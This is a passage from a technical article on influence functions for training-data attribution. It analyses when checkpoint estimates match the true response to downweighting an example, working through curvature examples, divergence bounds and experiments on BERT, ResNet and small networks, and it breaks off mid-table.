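d‖x‖/dt ≤ −h⋆‖x‖ + L_H d(t)‖x‖ + K d(t).

Solving this inequality from time 0 to T gives a bound on the time gap:

‖r(T) − r⋆‖ ≤ e^(L_H S) [ e^(−h⋆T)‖r⋆‖ + K ∫ e^(−h⋆(T−s)) d(s) ds ],

where the integral runs from 0 to T. The first term in the brackets is the influence that has not yet had time to build up. The second is the effect of the drift, and its exponential factor discounts drift from early in training.

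For the quadratic model with curvatures 1 and 0.01, L_H and K are both zero, and the bound is exact along each direction. At flow time 10, it gives a time gap of 90.5g along the low-curvature direction.

The bound can be loose when the drift matters. In the data-fitting example, the run stops at θ = 3 after a flow time of 1.39. The influence that has yet to build up contributes +1.5 to the error and the drift contributes −1.39, so the true gap is 0.11. The bound adds the absolute values of these two contributions, which gives 2.9.

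The factor e^(L_H S) allows for curvature that is lower along the path than at the minimum. If every eigenvalue of the Hessian stays at or above h⋆ for the whole run, the factor drops out. The result then has the same form as a bound in Li and Giessing (2026), in *Statistical Inference on Gradient Flows*, for the distance between gradient flow on a finite sample and on the full population. Their bound adds up the differences between the two gradients along the path, with the same exponential discount for early differences. With downweighting in place of sampling, it shows that reducing the weight of example k by ε moves the parameters by at most

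ε ∫ e^(−h⋆(T−s)) ‖∇ℓₖ(θ(s))‖ ds,

provided that the downweighted loss also has curvature of at least h⋆ everywhere. This holds at any stopping time. If the curvature can be negative, Li and Giessing's bound grows exponentially with T, which they give as a reason for their more detailed analysis.

For a network that starts far from its minimum, e^(L_H S) can make the finite-time bound useless. The bound can instead be applied from a later time t₀, when the parameters are already near the minimum. S is then counted from t₀, and the starting error is ‖r(t₀) − r⋆‖ instead of ‖r⋆‖. This error could be large if negative curvature amplified the response early in training.

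### Comparing the checkpoint estimate with the run

The total gap between the checkpoint estimate and the response is at most the sum of the location gap and the time gap. From the exact expression in the previous section, the location gap is at most

K d(T)/h_T,

where h_T is the smallest curvature at the checkpoint, assumed positive. Since the curvature changes by at most L_H per unit of distance, h_T is at least h⋆ − L_H d(T). Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the drift d(T) is at most ‖∇L(θ_T)‖/μ.

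Take h⋆, L_H, L_g and ‖r⋆‖ equal to 1, so that K = 2, and let the drift be 0.1e^(−t). The integrated drift is then 0.1. Because the converged influence has length 1, the bounds are also relative errors:

| Flow time | Time gap, at most | Location gap, at most | Total gap, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.076 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.027 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.0013 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.00015 | 0.000009 | 0.00016 |

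At flow time 5, half of the bound on the time gap comes from influence that has not built up yet and half from drift. The bound on the location gap is about eleven times smaller.

Low curvature makes a large difference here too. If h⋆ is 0.1 and the drift is 0.1e^(−0.1t), with the other constants unchanged, the bound on the time gap at flow time 5 is 3.3, more than three times the influence. The bound drops below 0.01 only at a flow time of about 85.

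A small gradient at the checkpoint, together with the curvature, can therefore show that the location gap is small, but not that the time gap is. If a fine-tuning run starts exactly at the minimum, its drift is zero throughout and the checkpoint estimate equals the converged influence. The response still starts at zero, however, and after a flow time of 1 along a direction of curvature 1 it has reached only 63% of the converged influence. Bounding the time gap requires knowing how long the run was and, in general, how far it was from the minimum along the way.

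### A test on concrete strength

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the compressive strength of concrete from eight input values. Their network had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 4,800 parameters, which is small enough to compute and invert the full Hessian. They used both unrolled differentiation and influence functions to predict how removing training data would change the network's output on 103 test points. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of predictions at different stages of training.

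The correlation rose to about 90% late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates. Both results fit the theorem, because longer training gives the response more time to approach its limit and smaller steps keep SGD closer to gradient flow.

The setup does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly. It uses momentum and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each gradient), which the theorem's SGD update does not include, and the paper describes a learning-rate warm-up but no later decay. The agreement is therefore some evidence that the result extends beyond the stated conditions. But the theorem predicts that the two responses become equal apart from the null-space part, and a correlation cannot fully test this because it ignores scale. The correlation also compares changes across test points, whereas most users want to rank training examples.

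When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the null-space component from the unrolled response and recomputed the correlations, the new curves were almost indistinguishable from the old ones. The gradient of the network's output on a test point also had only a tiny component in the null space.

A plausible reason is that, with squared error, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian has positive curvature along the output gradient of every training example. A test point that resembles the training data should have a similar output gradient, so moving the parameters in a flat direction should hardly change its prediction. This may not hold for test points very different from the training data.

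In practice, the null space depends on a numerical cutoff. The computation treated eigenvalues below 0.0001 times the largest one as zero, so it also discarded directions with low but nonzero curvature. The response takes longest to build up in those directions, and an exact inverse would magnify them most. Part of the good agreement may therefore come from the cutoff. The projection test suggests that the discarded directions contributed little to the unrolled predictions, but the paper does not report how influence functions perform without the cutoff.

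### A result for random final parameters

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence function without following a training run. They model the final parameters as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−βL(θ)), and let β grow so that the draws concentrate on the global minima. They then find the small shift θ + εr(θ) that brings the distribution for the ordinary loss closest to the one for the downweighted loss, measuring the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence. To leading order in ε, the best shift minimizes ½rᵀHr − gᵀr at each minimum, and H⁺g does so. This is the quadratic q(r) that gradient flow descends when H and g are constant, and adding a null-space vector to r again makes no difference at this order. The result assumes that example k has the same loss at every global minimum, since otherwise downweighting it would make some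 minima more probable than others, which a small shift could not reproduce. Unlike *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which averages over parameters near the trained model, the result applies only in the limit where all the probability lies at the global minima. It therefore supports using influence functions for fully trained models but gives no error estimate for a checkpoint saved before reaching a minimum.

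## When the response stays bounded and when it grows

The convergence theorem requires the integrated drift to be finite, and its proof uses this condition to keep the response bounded. Losses with a single parameter can be solved exactly, so they show what happens when the condition fails. In one case below, the response grows forever, while in another it approaches the checkpoint estimate even though the parameters never converge.

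### A minimum with no curvature

Take the loss L(θ) = ¼θ⁴ and an example whose gradient is cθ, with c > 0. The minimum is at 0, the gradient of L is θ³ and the curvature is 3θ², which vanishes at the minimum. Gradient flow from θ = 1 follows

θ(t) = 1/√(1 + 2t).

The parameter's path has a finite total length of 1, but the integrated drift up to time T is √(1 + 2T) − 1, which grows without limit as T increases.

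The response equation is dr/dt = −3θ²r + cθ. It is easier to solve with θ in place of time. Dividing by dθ/dt = −θ³ gives

dr/dθ = 3r/θ − c/θ².

The solution that starts from r = 0 at θ = 1 is

r = (c/4θ)(1 − θ⁴).

The checkpoint estimate is cθ/(3θ²) = c/(3θ). The response is therefore ¾(1 − θ⁴) times the estimate, and this ratio settles at 3/4. Since 1/θ = √(1 + 2t), both quantities grow like the square root of time:

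| Flow time T | Response | Estimate without damping | Estimate with damping 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38c | 0.58c | 0.29c |
| 10 | 1.14c | 1.53c | 0.90c |
| 100 | 3.54c | 4.73c | 2.83c |
| 1,000 | 11.2c | 14.9c | 8.94c |

The 1/T rule for damping works fairly well here, although it comes from a model with constant curvature. The damped estimate is 20% below the response, while the undamped one is 33% above it.

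The converged influence, computed with the pseudoinverse, is 0 because the gradient and the curvature are both zero at the minimum. Neither the checkpoint estimate nor the response approaches this value. The conclusion of the convergence theorem still holds, but only trivially, because zero curvature puts every direction in the null space, where the theorem does not restrict the response.

A developer could not detect this from the loss curve. At flow time 100 the loss is about 0.000006 and the gradient about 0.00035, so the run looks finished.

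### Why the response has no limit

The example loss ½cθ² has gradient cθ, so downweighting the example by ε gives the loss ¼θ⁴ − ½εcθ². The gradient of this loss is θ(θ² − cε), and for positive ε its minimum moves from 0 to √(cε). The square root has infinite slope at ε = 0, so the response has no finite derivative to converge to and grows without limit as the run approaches the minimum.

For any actual change in weight, the separation between the two runs stays finite. With c = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the new minimum is at 0.01. At flow time 5,000, the linear prediction εr is 0.0025 and the true separation is 0.0026. At flow time 1,000,000, the prediction is 0.035 but the true separation is 0.0093. Increasing the example's weight by the same amount leaves the minimum at 0, so the two runs eventually meet again, although the linear prediction has the same size as before.

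The outcome depends on how quickly the example's gradient vanishes near the minimum. For three different gradients on the same loss, the late-training results are:

| Gradient of the example | Checkpoint estimate | Response | Shift of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cθ | c/(3θ) | c/(4θ) | √(cε) |
| cθ² | c/3 | c/3 | cε |
| cθ³ | cθ/3 | cθ/2 | 0 |

In the middle row, the response is bounded and agrees with the checkpoint estimate even though the integrated drift is infinite. Both correctly describe runs that stop long before a flow time of 1/(cε)², but much longer runs reach the new minimum at cε, which is three times as far away as either predicts. The estimate and the response can therefore agree with each other and still fail to predict the effect of a finite change in weight after very long training.

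### Path length and integrated drift

Exponential convergence, which the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality guarantees, makes both the path length and the integrated drift finite.

With slower convergence, the path length can be finite while the integrated drift is infinite. If the drift shrinks like t^(−p) along a straight path, the path length is finite for every positive p, but the integrated drift is finite only when p is greater than 1. The quartic loss has p = ½, so its integrated drift is infinite.

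One might hope for a loss with no curvature at its minimum whose drift still shrinks fast enough. With one parameter, the theorem's smoothness assumption rules this out. Suppose the curvature is zero at the minimum θ = 0 and changes by at most L_H per unit of distance. The gradient at θ is then at most ½L_Hθ², so 1/θ grows at a rate of at most ½L_H. Starting from θ₀ > 0, this means

θ(t) ≥ 1/(1/θ₀ + ½L_H t).

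The integral of the right-hand side grows like log t, so the integrated drift is infinite. So the smoothness assumption and the condition on integrated drift together require positive curvature at a one-parameter minimum. With more parameters, the minimum can be flat in some directions, as long as the run makes its final approach along a direction in which the loss is curved. The two-weight network with loss ½ + ½a²(1 + b²) is an example.

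### A loss with no minimum

Cross-entropy without a penalty on large parameters often has no minimum. If a model already classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. For two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ measures how far the output is on the correct side of the decision boundary. When θ is large, the loss is close to e^(−θ).

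So take L(θ) = e^(−θ) and an example with loss ae^(−θ). Gradient flow from θ = 0 follows θ(t) = log(1 + t). The path length is infinite, and there is no end point from which to measure the drift. The curvature is e^(−θ) and the example's gradient is −ae^(−θ), so the checkpoint estimate equals −a at every checkpoint. Since e^(−θ) = 1/(1 + t), the response equation is

dr/dt = −(r + a)/(1 + t),

and its solution is r = −at/(1 + t). The response is −0.91a at flow time 10 and −0.99a at flow time 100, so it tends to the checkpoint estimate. Downweighting multiplies the loss by 1 − aε, which only slows the run down. The slower run stays behind by a distance that levels off at about aε.

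The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for the response to settle. The estimate works here because the example's gradient and the curvature shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant.

Damping prevents this cancellation. With a fixed damping of 0.01, the estimate at flow time 1,000 is −0.09a, while the response is −0.999a. Even with damping of 1/T, the estimate is only about half the response, because the curvature is also about 1/T.

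The agreement also depends on the example. Suppose the model classifies one example with twice the usual margin, so that its loss is ae^(−2θ), and that the example contributes negligibly to L. The checkpoint estimate is then −2a/(1 + t) and the response is −2a log(1 + t)/(1 + t). Both tend to zero, and so does the gap between them, but the ratio of the response to the estimate is log(1 + t). At flow time 100, the estimate is therefore 4.6 times too small. The response is larger because it includes the example's effect from early in training, when the example's gradient was much bigger.

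### Constant learning rates

SGD with a constant learning rate usually has an infinite path length and an infinite integrated drift. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) explains that the parameters keep oscillating around a mean instead of converging to a point, even on a strongly convex loss.

In a one-parameter model with curvature 1, gradient noise of standard deviation 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter eventually fluctuates around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Each unit of flow time then adds about 0.8 to the path length and 0.06 to the integrated drift. A learning rate 100 times smaller reduces the added drift tenfold but leaves the added path length almost unchanged, because the steps are smaller but there are more of them.

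Iutzeler, Pauwels and Vaiter (2024) prove in *Derivatives of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the response can still stay bounded when the loss is strongly convex on every batch. Their result covers derivatives with respect to any parameter of the loss, including the weight of an example. They treat the recursion for the derivative as SGD on a quadratic problem whose solution is the converged influence, with an extra error proportional to the drift. For a small enough constant learning rate η, the response stays bounded and eventually fluctuates around the converged influence at a typical distance of at most a constant times √η. If the learning rate decays in proportion to 1/k, where k is the step number, the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as (log k)²/k.

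This result fills a gap in the convergence theorem, which assumes that the response is bounded under SGD. However, the result requires strong convexity.

Iutzeler and colleagues also identify an exception, the interpolation regime, in which a constant learning rate gives exponential convergence. In this regime, a single parameter setting minimizes the loss on every batch, so the noise vanishes at the solution, and path length and integrated drift are finite. This case is of little interest for downweighting, because if every example has zero gradient at the solution, every converged influence is zero.

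### Negative curvature

So far the curvature has been positive or has shrunk toward zero. Negative curvature has a much stronger effect on the response. Suppose a run spends a flow time of 10 in a region where the curvature is −0.5 and the example's gradient is a constant g. The response equation becomes dr/dt = 0.5r + g, which gives

r(10) = 2g(e⁵ − 1) ≈ 295g.

The undamped formula gives g/(−0.5) = −2g, which has the wrong sign and is about 150 times too small in magnitude. Damping of 0.6 changes the estimate to 10g, which has the right sign but is still about 30 times too small.

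The formula's value of −2g is the shift in the top of the ridge per unit of ε. Near the top, the loss is −¼θ², and downweighting the example moves the top to −2gε. A run that starts to the right of the ridge now starts 2gε further from the top. Over the 10 units of flow time, negative curvature multiplies the distance from the top by e⁵, or about 148. The response measures how far apart the original and downweighted runs are after this growth.

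Even the response can fail very close to the ridge. A run that starts at −gε is to the left of the old top and to the right of the new one, so the original and downweighted runs descend on opposite sides and may end in different minima. No derivative can predict the distance between those minima.

A large response can shrink later in training. If the run moves into a valley with curvature +0.5 and the same example gradient, the response decays toward the converged influence of 2g and comes within 10% of it after another 14.6 units of flow time. If the run instead moves into a flat region where the example's gradient is zero, the response stays at 295g. This is how the null-space component in the convergence theorem can become large.

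Training that proceeds in stages can produce such temporary peaks. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer linear network to map objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine to lists of their features. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. They retrained it without one object and compared the losses on the other objects throughout training.

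The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, but hurt once the network began to separate mammals from birds. The sign of an example's influence can therefore depend on when training stops, even in a network this simple. The influence between objects also peaked when the network started to learn a new distinction. In a further experiment, removing an example only during a short window of training did the most damage in the window where the influence measure peaked. A damped influence function evaluated along the run showed similar changes, so the checkpoint estimate can pick up at least some of them.

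### An exponential bound on divergence

Schioppa and colleagues argue that growth in the response is the main limit on what influence functions can predict. Their Theorem 3 compares a run on the original loss with a run on a loss changed by a small amount ε. Both start from the same parameters and use the same batches. Suppose that the change alters the gradient by at most Cε, and that the loss and its gradient each change by at most A per unit of distance in the region that the runs visit. Then after T steps the distance between the runs is at most

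Cε Σηₛ (1 + exp(2A Σηₛ)),

where Σηₛ is the flow time.

The proof bounds the distance u between the two runs. At step s, the change in the loss adds at most ηₛCε to u. The runs also have different parameters, so their gradients differ by up to Au, which adds at most ηₛAu. Applying a discrete version of Grönwall's inequality to these two contributions gives the exponential.

The argument uses only the size of the curvature, so it treats a steep valley as if it were a steep ridge. With A set to the size of the curvature and C set to g, the constant-curvature models show how much this matters at flow time 10:

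| Curvature | True response | Bound on the distance, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00g | 4,900,000,000g |
| 0.01 | 9.52g | 22g |
| −0.5 | 295g | 220,000g |

The exponential form is still right for the worst case. The continuous version of the inequality gives the bound g(e^(AT) − 1)/A, and the model with curvature −0.5 attains it exactly.

### Measurements on BERT and ResNet

Schioppa and colleagues call the bound pessimistic, so they measured the divergence directly. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and trained a ResNet image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They continued training from an intermediate checkpoint with and without extra weight on 16 examples, and kept all sources of randomness fixed.

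The distance grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the fitted growth rates ranged from 30 to 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, a growth rate of 100 would double the distance about every 700 steps.

The growth rate depended on ε, which is evidence that the runs had left the range where a linear prediction works. If the distance were ε times the response, changing ε would shift the curve of distance on a log scale up or down without changing its slope. The measured rates therefore should not be read as growth rates of the response itself. They do support Schioppa and colleagues' broader conclusion that a first-order prediction breaks down over long retraining. BERT was also trained with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's steps, so its growth rates do not translate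 directly into curvatures.

A second experiment tested the predictions by computing influence scores at a checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples. It then continued training with slightly less weight on one training example at a time, and correlated the scores with the changes in test loss at every step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, it was never high, peaking at about 0.3 for a score based on gradients alone, and it faded more slowly. The correlation also faded for the language model T5 and a vision transformer. BERT's correlation faded more slowly under SGD than under Adam.

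Fading can occur without the runs diverging. The gradient-based score, TracIn, takes the dot product of the training and test gradients. This is the correct first-order prediction for a very short continuation, because the response is initially the example's gradient multiplied by the flow time. Later, curvature can change the ranking of the examples, as it does in the quadratic model with curvatures 1 and 0.01, where the runs do not diverge.

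That explanation does not work for inverse-Hessian scores. These scores describe the limit of the response, so they should become more accurate as training continues near a minimum with positive curvature. If their correlation also fades, either the checkpoint was too far from such a minimum or the change in weight took the runs outside the linear range.

The choice of algorithm for the inverse Hessian also affected these scores. The usual one, conjugate gradient, assumes that all curvatures are positive. It produced scores with no predictive power at any step, so Schioppa and colleagues switched to conjugate residual, a related algorithm that doesn't assume this.

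They conclude that influence functions should predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and they tested one such use, correcting wrong predictions. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. This corrected far more errors than the same procedure on random examples with the predicted label for BERT, but raised the success rate by only 2% for ResNet.

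### Do small changes always grow?

Later measurements are more mixed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on identical batches. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two copies end up in different regions of low loss. This sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialized ones. In some cases, though, more pre-training made language models less stable.

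The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, although a linear model of the dynamics would suggest that it should. This experiment changes the weights once, while Schioppa and colleagues change the loss at every step. But both experiments depend on how training changes a small existing separation.

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports exponential growth followed by saturation in a small fully connected network. In one of its examples, the growth lasts about 30 epochs. An experiment that covers only the growth phase could therefore make the growth look unbounded, even though it would level off with longer training.

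The learning rate can also cause growth. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the separation between nearby runs along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. The separation grows if h is negative or if h is greater than 2/η, because in the second case the step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. At a learning rate of 0.1, curvatures above 20 make nearby runs separate. Gradient flow has no such limit, so results about gradient flow don't cover this instability.

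Negative curvature may matter more for the ResNet of Schioppa and colleagues, whose most negative eigenvalue was about −5. At its initial learning rate of 0.1, each step would multiply a separation in that direction by 1.5. If the curvature stayed the same for ten steps, the separation would grow 58-fold.

### Reconciling the two theorems

The divergence bound and the convergence theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues are compatible because they use different information about the curvature. The divergence bound uses the size of the curvature over the whole run, so its exponent, 2A times the flow time, keeps growing. The convergence theorem uses the sign of the curvature at the minimum, where curvature can only shrink the error or leave it unchanged. Its exponent, L_H times the integrated drift, covers only the difference between the curvature along the path and at the end point, and it stays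 bounded if the integrated drift is finite.

Li and Giessing provide a bound that contains both phases. They write the response as

r(T) = ∫ Π(T, s) ∇ℓₖ(θ(s)) ds, integrated from 0 to T.

The matrix Π(T, s) describes what happens by time T to a small separation that exists at time s. Suppose the smallest curvature is never below λ₀, which may be negative, and that after time t⋆ it stays above some λ⋆ > 0. Then

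‖Π(T, s)‖ ≤ e^((λ⋆ − λ₀)t⋆) e^(−λ⋆(T − s)).

The first factor allows for growth early in training, and the second accounts for the later decay. Integrating over s shows that the response never exceeds A⋆ times the largest example gradient on the path, where A⋆ = e^((λ⋆ − λ₀)t⋆)/λ⋆.

A⋆ is about 44,000 for the run that stays at curvature −0.5 for a flow time of 10 and then enters a valley with curvature 0.5. The response peaks at 295g, so the bound is very loose, but it holds at every stopping time. The divergence bound would keep growing after the run entered the valley.

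The BERT and ResNet runs continued from intermediate checkpoints, and Schioppa and colleagues did not show that the runs reached a region of positive curvature. Their measurements therefore do not contradict the convergence theorem, but the theorem offers little reassurance about such runs, because they may never have reached the stage of training it describes.

### When the linear prediction holds at every stopping time

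The linear prediction can be inaccurate even when the response is bounded, as in the earlier example of the quartic loss with gradient cθ². Li and Giessing prove that the difference between gradient flow on a sample of n observations and on the whole population is approximately linear in the sampling error. The linear term follows the same response equation, here along the population path. Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the remaining error is small compared with 1/√n at all stopping times at once.

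Their main assumptions are:

- The population flow converges exponentially to a stationary point.
- The gradients of individual observations have finite variance and do not change too quickly with the parameters.
- The Hessian of the population loss is locally Lipschitz continuous.
- The smallest curvature along the path eventually stays above a positive constant.

The loss may be non-convex, and the path may cross regions of negative curvature before it reaches the final valley. The quartic loss violates the first and last assumptions, and its linear prediction does fail at late times.

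The same argument applies to downweighting a single example. Let G be the largest example gradient along the path, and let L_g and L_H again limit how fast the example's gradient and the Hessian change. For small ε, the error of the linear prediction is at most about

ε²A⋆²G(L_g + ½L_H A⋆G).

Removing the example completely corresponds to ε = 1/N. If the other constants are 1 and the curvature is always at least 0.1, then A⋆ is 10. With 10,000 training examples, the error is at most about 0.6% of the bound on the linear prediction. With the A⋆ of 44,000 from the ridge example, the same formula is informative only with more than about a billion training examples. Early negative curvature can therefore make the guarantee useless in practice even though the response eventually settles.

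Li and Giessing also prove that the response travels a finite distance over the whole of training. This is a separate property from the parameters traveling a finite distance. On the quartic loss with gradient cθ, the parameter travels a distance of 1 while the response travels infinitely far. On the exponential loss, the parameter travels infinitely far, but the response moves only from 0 to −a.

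They use the response of every observation to compute confidence intervals alongside training. In simulations with 1,000 observations and five predictors, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.4% to 96.4% of runs, depending on the model and the parameter. One of the models, phase retrieval, has a non-convex loss. The runs continued until the gradient was almost zero, so they do not test the guarantee at early stopping times.

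The approximation became less reliable as the number of parameters grew while the amount of data stayed fixed, especially for logistic regression and phase retrieval. The theory assumes a fixed number of parameters and full-batch training, with SGD left to future work. It also assumes positive curvature, which the flat minima of large networks violate.

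## Tests on networks stopped before convergence

Large networks have flat minima, so Li and Giessing's guarantees do not cover them. Researchers therefore have to test the accuracy of influence functions on these networks by experiment, and the result depends on what they use as ground truth. They can retrain from the original initialization for the same number of steps, which measures the response, or retrain until the loss stops falling, which measures the converged influence.

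Many researchers instead continue training from the checkpoint without the example, mainly because this takes less compute. The effect of removing the example then follows the response equation, but it starts from zero at the checkpoint and leaves out the example's effect on earlier training. It is roughly the example's gradient multiplied by the additional flow time after a short continuation, and it approaches the converged influence after a long one that ends at a minimum with positive curvature.

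### Koh and Liang's convolutional network

Koh and Liang tested the formula on the small digit classifier they had stopped after 500,000 steps. They picked a digit that the network misread and computed estimates with damping of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and continued training for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the test loss was 0.86. They concluded that influence functions give meaningful results even without convergence.

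Their ground truth was the effect on a continuation of training only 6% as long as the original run. They did not subtract the effect of the extra training itself, but if that effect is the same for every image, it does not change the Pearson correlation. The choice of images matters more, because a high correlation among the 100 images with the largest scores is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

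The test also does not isolate the effect of stopping early, because Koh and Liang did not repeat it after the second 500,000 steps. The correlation might have been higher then, or much the same.

### Failures in networks that had converged

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether this success extended to other networks and reached a pessimistic conclusion. They tested networks ranging from tiny ones trained on Iris, a set of flower measurements, to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs.

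The Iris tests are the most useful here because those networks had converged. Basu and colleagues trained them for 60,000 steps of gradient descent on the full dataset, so there was no batch noise, and computed the exact Hessian. They then removed one flower at a time and trained for 7,500 more steps from the minimum. The measured effect of each removal was therefore close to the converged influence, provided 7,500 steps were enough for the effect to build up.

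Rankings were compared on the test flower with the highest loss, using the most influential sixth of the training flowers. A network with one hidden layer of five units reached a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with weight decay (an L2 penalty on the parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the drop was considerable by a depth of eight.

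Early stopping cannot easily explain these failures, but the length of the retraining might. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001. By the 1/T rule, that damping corresponds to a flow time of 1,000, and the 7,500 retraining steps reach that time only if the learning rate is about 0.13. At a lower learning rate, the estimate would correspond to a much longer run than the actual retraining and would be too large along low-curvature directions. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, so the response builds up faster.

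Basu and colleagues partly attribute the effect of depth to the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which grew as they added layers. But high curvature alone does not make the formula inaccurate, because on a quadratic loss the formula gives the exact derivative at any positive curvature. The formula becomes less accurate when the curvature changes quickly between nearby parameters, and such changes may also be more common in deep networks. Another possible explanation is that 60,000 steps brought the shallow networks closer to a minimum than the deep ones.

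The effect of width may not be general either. According to Wei and colleagues, a 2022 analysis by Zhang and Zhang found that influence functions become more accurate as two-layer networks get wider.

Basu and colleagues also trained a six-layer convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, much as Koh and Liang had done. With weight decay, the estimates again agreed with retraining for the 100 most influential images. The correlation fell significantly for 100 images around the 30th percentile of influence. Part of that drop is probably statistical, because the scores of these images were closer together, so the same amount of error lowers the correlation more. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for both groups.

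Bae and colleagues later traced most of the mismatch with retraining to differences between the training problems, not to errors in computing the formula. That weakens the case against the formula, but it also means that Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 is not a general measure of accuracy. Randomness in retraining is a second explanation for low correlations. Basu and colleagues had already found that their retraining results on ImageNet were noisy.

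### Noise that looks like approximation error

Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured how much this noise matters. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the strength of concrete, then retrained it from scratch for the same 580 steps with one example removed. The ground truth was therefore the removal's effect on the stopped run, which the response approximates. They predicted this effect by unrolled differentiation.

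With single runs, the correlation between the predicted outputs and those of the retrained models was close to zero. When both were averaged over random seeds, which set the initialization and the order of the data, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 90% with hundreds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the improvement did not come from shared randomness.

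A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose a method predicts every example's effect perfectly, but the outputs vary between runs by ten times as much as the effects vary between examples. With n retraining runs per example, the expected correlation is about

1/√(1 + 100/n).

This is 0.10 with one run per example, 0.71 with 100 and 0.89 with 400, so a researcher who used only one run per example would conclude that this perfect method hardly works.

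The experiment shows that noise can hide a good prediction, but that prediction came from unrolled differentiation, which does not assume convergence, so the result does not show that the checkpoint estimate is also good. In the paper's separate test of the convergence theorem, influence functions reached a correlation of about 90% with unrolled differentiation late in training. Even if both results applied to the same network and the same comparison, two correlations of 0.9 would guarantee only that the correlation between influence functions and retraining is at least 0.62.

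Noise also cannot explain the Iris results, because full-batch gradient descent from a fixed starting point has no randomness. Noise is a more plausible explanation for the results on the larger networks that Basu and colleagues tested.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared influence functions and unrolled differentiation against the same retraining runs. For each of 20 random subsets containing a tenth of the data, they trained 50 models without it. Only unrolled differentiation captured how the removals changed the variance of the outputs across seeds. Both methods extrapolate linearly from the same trained models, so influence functions must fall short either because they assume convergence or because of how they handle the Hessian. Using the exact Hessian did not remove the shortfall, so the convergence assumption is a likely cause.

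On MNIST, influence functions still identified training images whose removal reduced the variance of the network's output. But the size of the predicted changes could be badly wrong. Predictions from EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer's curvature separately, looked reasonable only after rescaling.

### Further training as a standard

Wei and colleagues made continued training from the checkpoint into an explicit standard for people who have only the final model. Let Δ be the change in the parameters after further training on all the data, and Δ₋ₖ the change after further training without example k. The influence of the example on a quantity m is then

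aₖ = E[m(θ_T + Δ₋ₖ) − m(θ_T + Δ)],

where E is the average over random batch orders. Subtracting the second term makes the same correction as two-stage retraining. Averaging over batch orders appears to be new.

Wei and colleagues used 100 seeds. They removed the example by subtracting a small multiple of its loss from every batch's loss, rather than by dropping it from its batch. This spreads the removal evenly over the run, so the result depends less on when the example would have appeared.

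On two datasets, subtracting the full-data run left an error that was the same for every example but varied from epoch to epoch. The main results were therefore computed by subtracting the average over all the leave-one-out runs instead. The resulting scores can be used to compare examples with one another, but they no longer measure the examples' average influence.

They trained small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and a BERT model on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They removed 100 training examples one at a time for each tabular dataset and 50 for the other two. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours. They then compared the true scores with eight sets of estimates by cosine similarity, which ignores a common scale factor but, unlike a correlation, penalizes a constant offset:

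| Method | Treatment of curvature | Agreement with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | None; takes the dot product of the two gradients | Among the highest at first, then falls |
| Grad-Cos | None; also scales each gradient to length 1 | Generally below Grad-Dot, also falls |
| DataInf | Simplified inverse for each layer | Very close to Grad-Dot, generally slightly higher |
| CG | Damped Gauss–Newton matrix, iterative solver | Stays level or rises, but below the peak of Grad-Dot |
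| LiSSA | Same matrix, random sampling of examples | Like CG on three tabular datasets, weaker on the larger tasks |
| LiSSA-H | Ordinary damped Hessian | Consistently below LiSSA |
| EK-FAC | Approximate Gauss–Newton matrix for each layer | Below LiSSA on three datasets, similar or better on three |
| TRAK with one model | Gauss–Newton matrix on compressed gradients | Poor |

The early lead of the gradient methods is surprising, since researchers usually consider influence functions the stronger approach. The quadratic model with curvatures 1 and 0.01 suggests an explanation. For the two examples compared earlier, A in the high-curvature direction and B in the low-curvature one, Grad-Dot gives scores of 20 and 1, and the influence function gives 20 and 100. The true scores depend on how long the further training lasts:

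| Further flow time | True score of A | True score of B | Similarity to Grad-Dot | Similarity to influence function |
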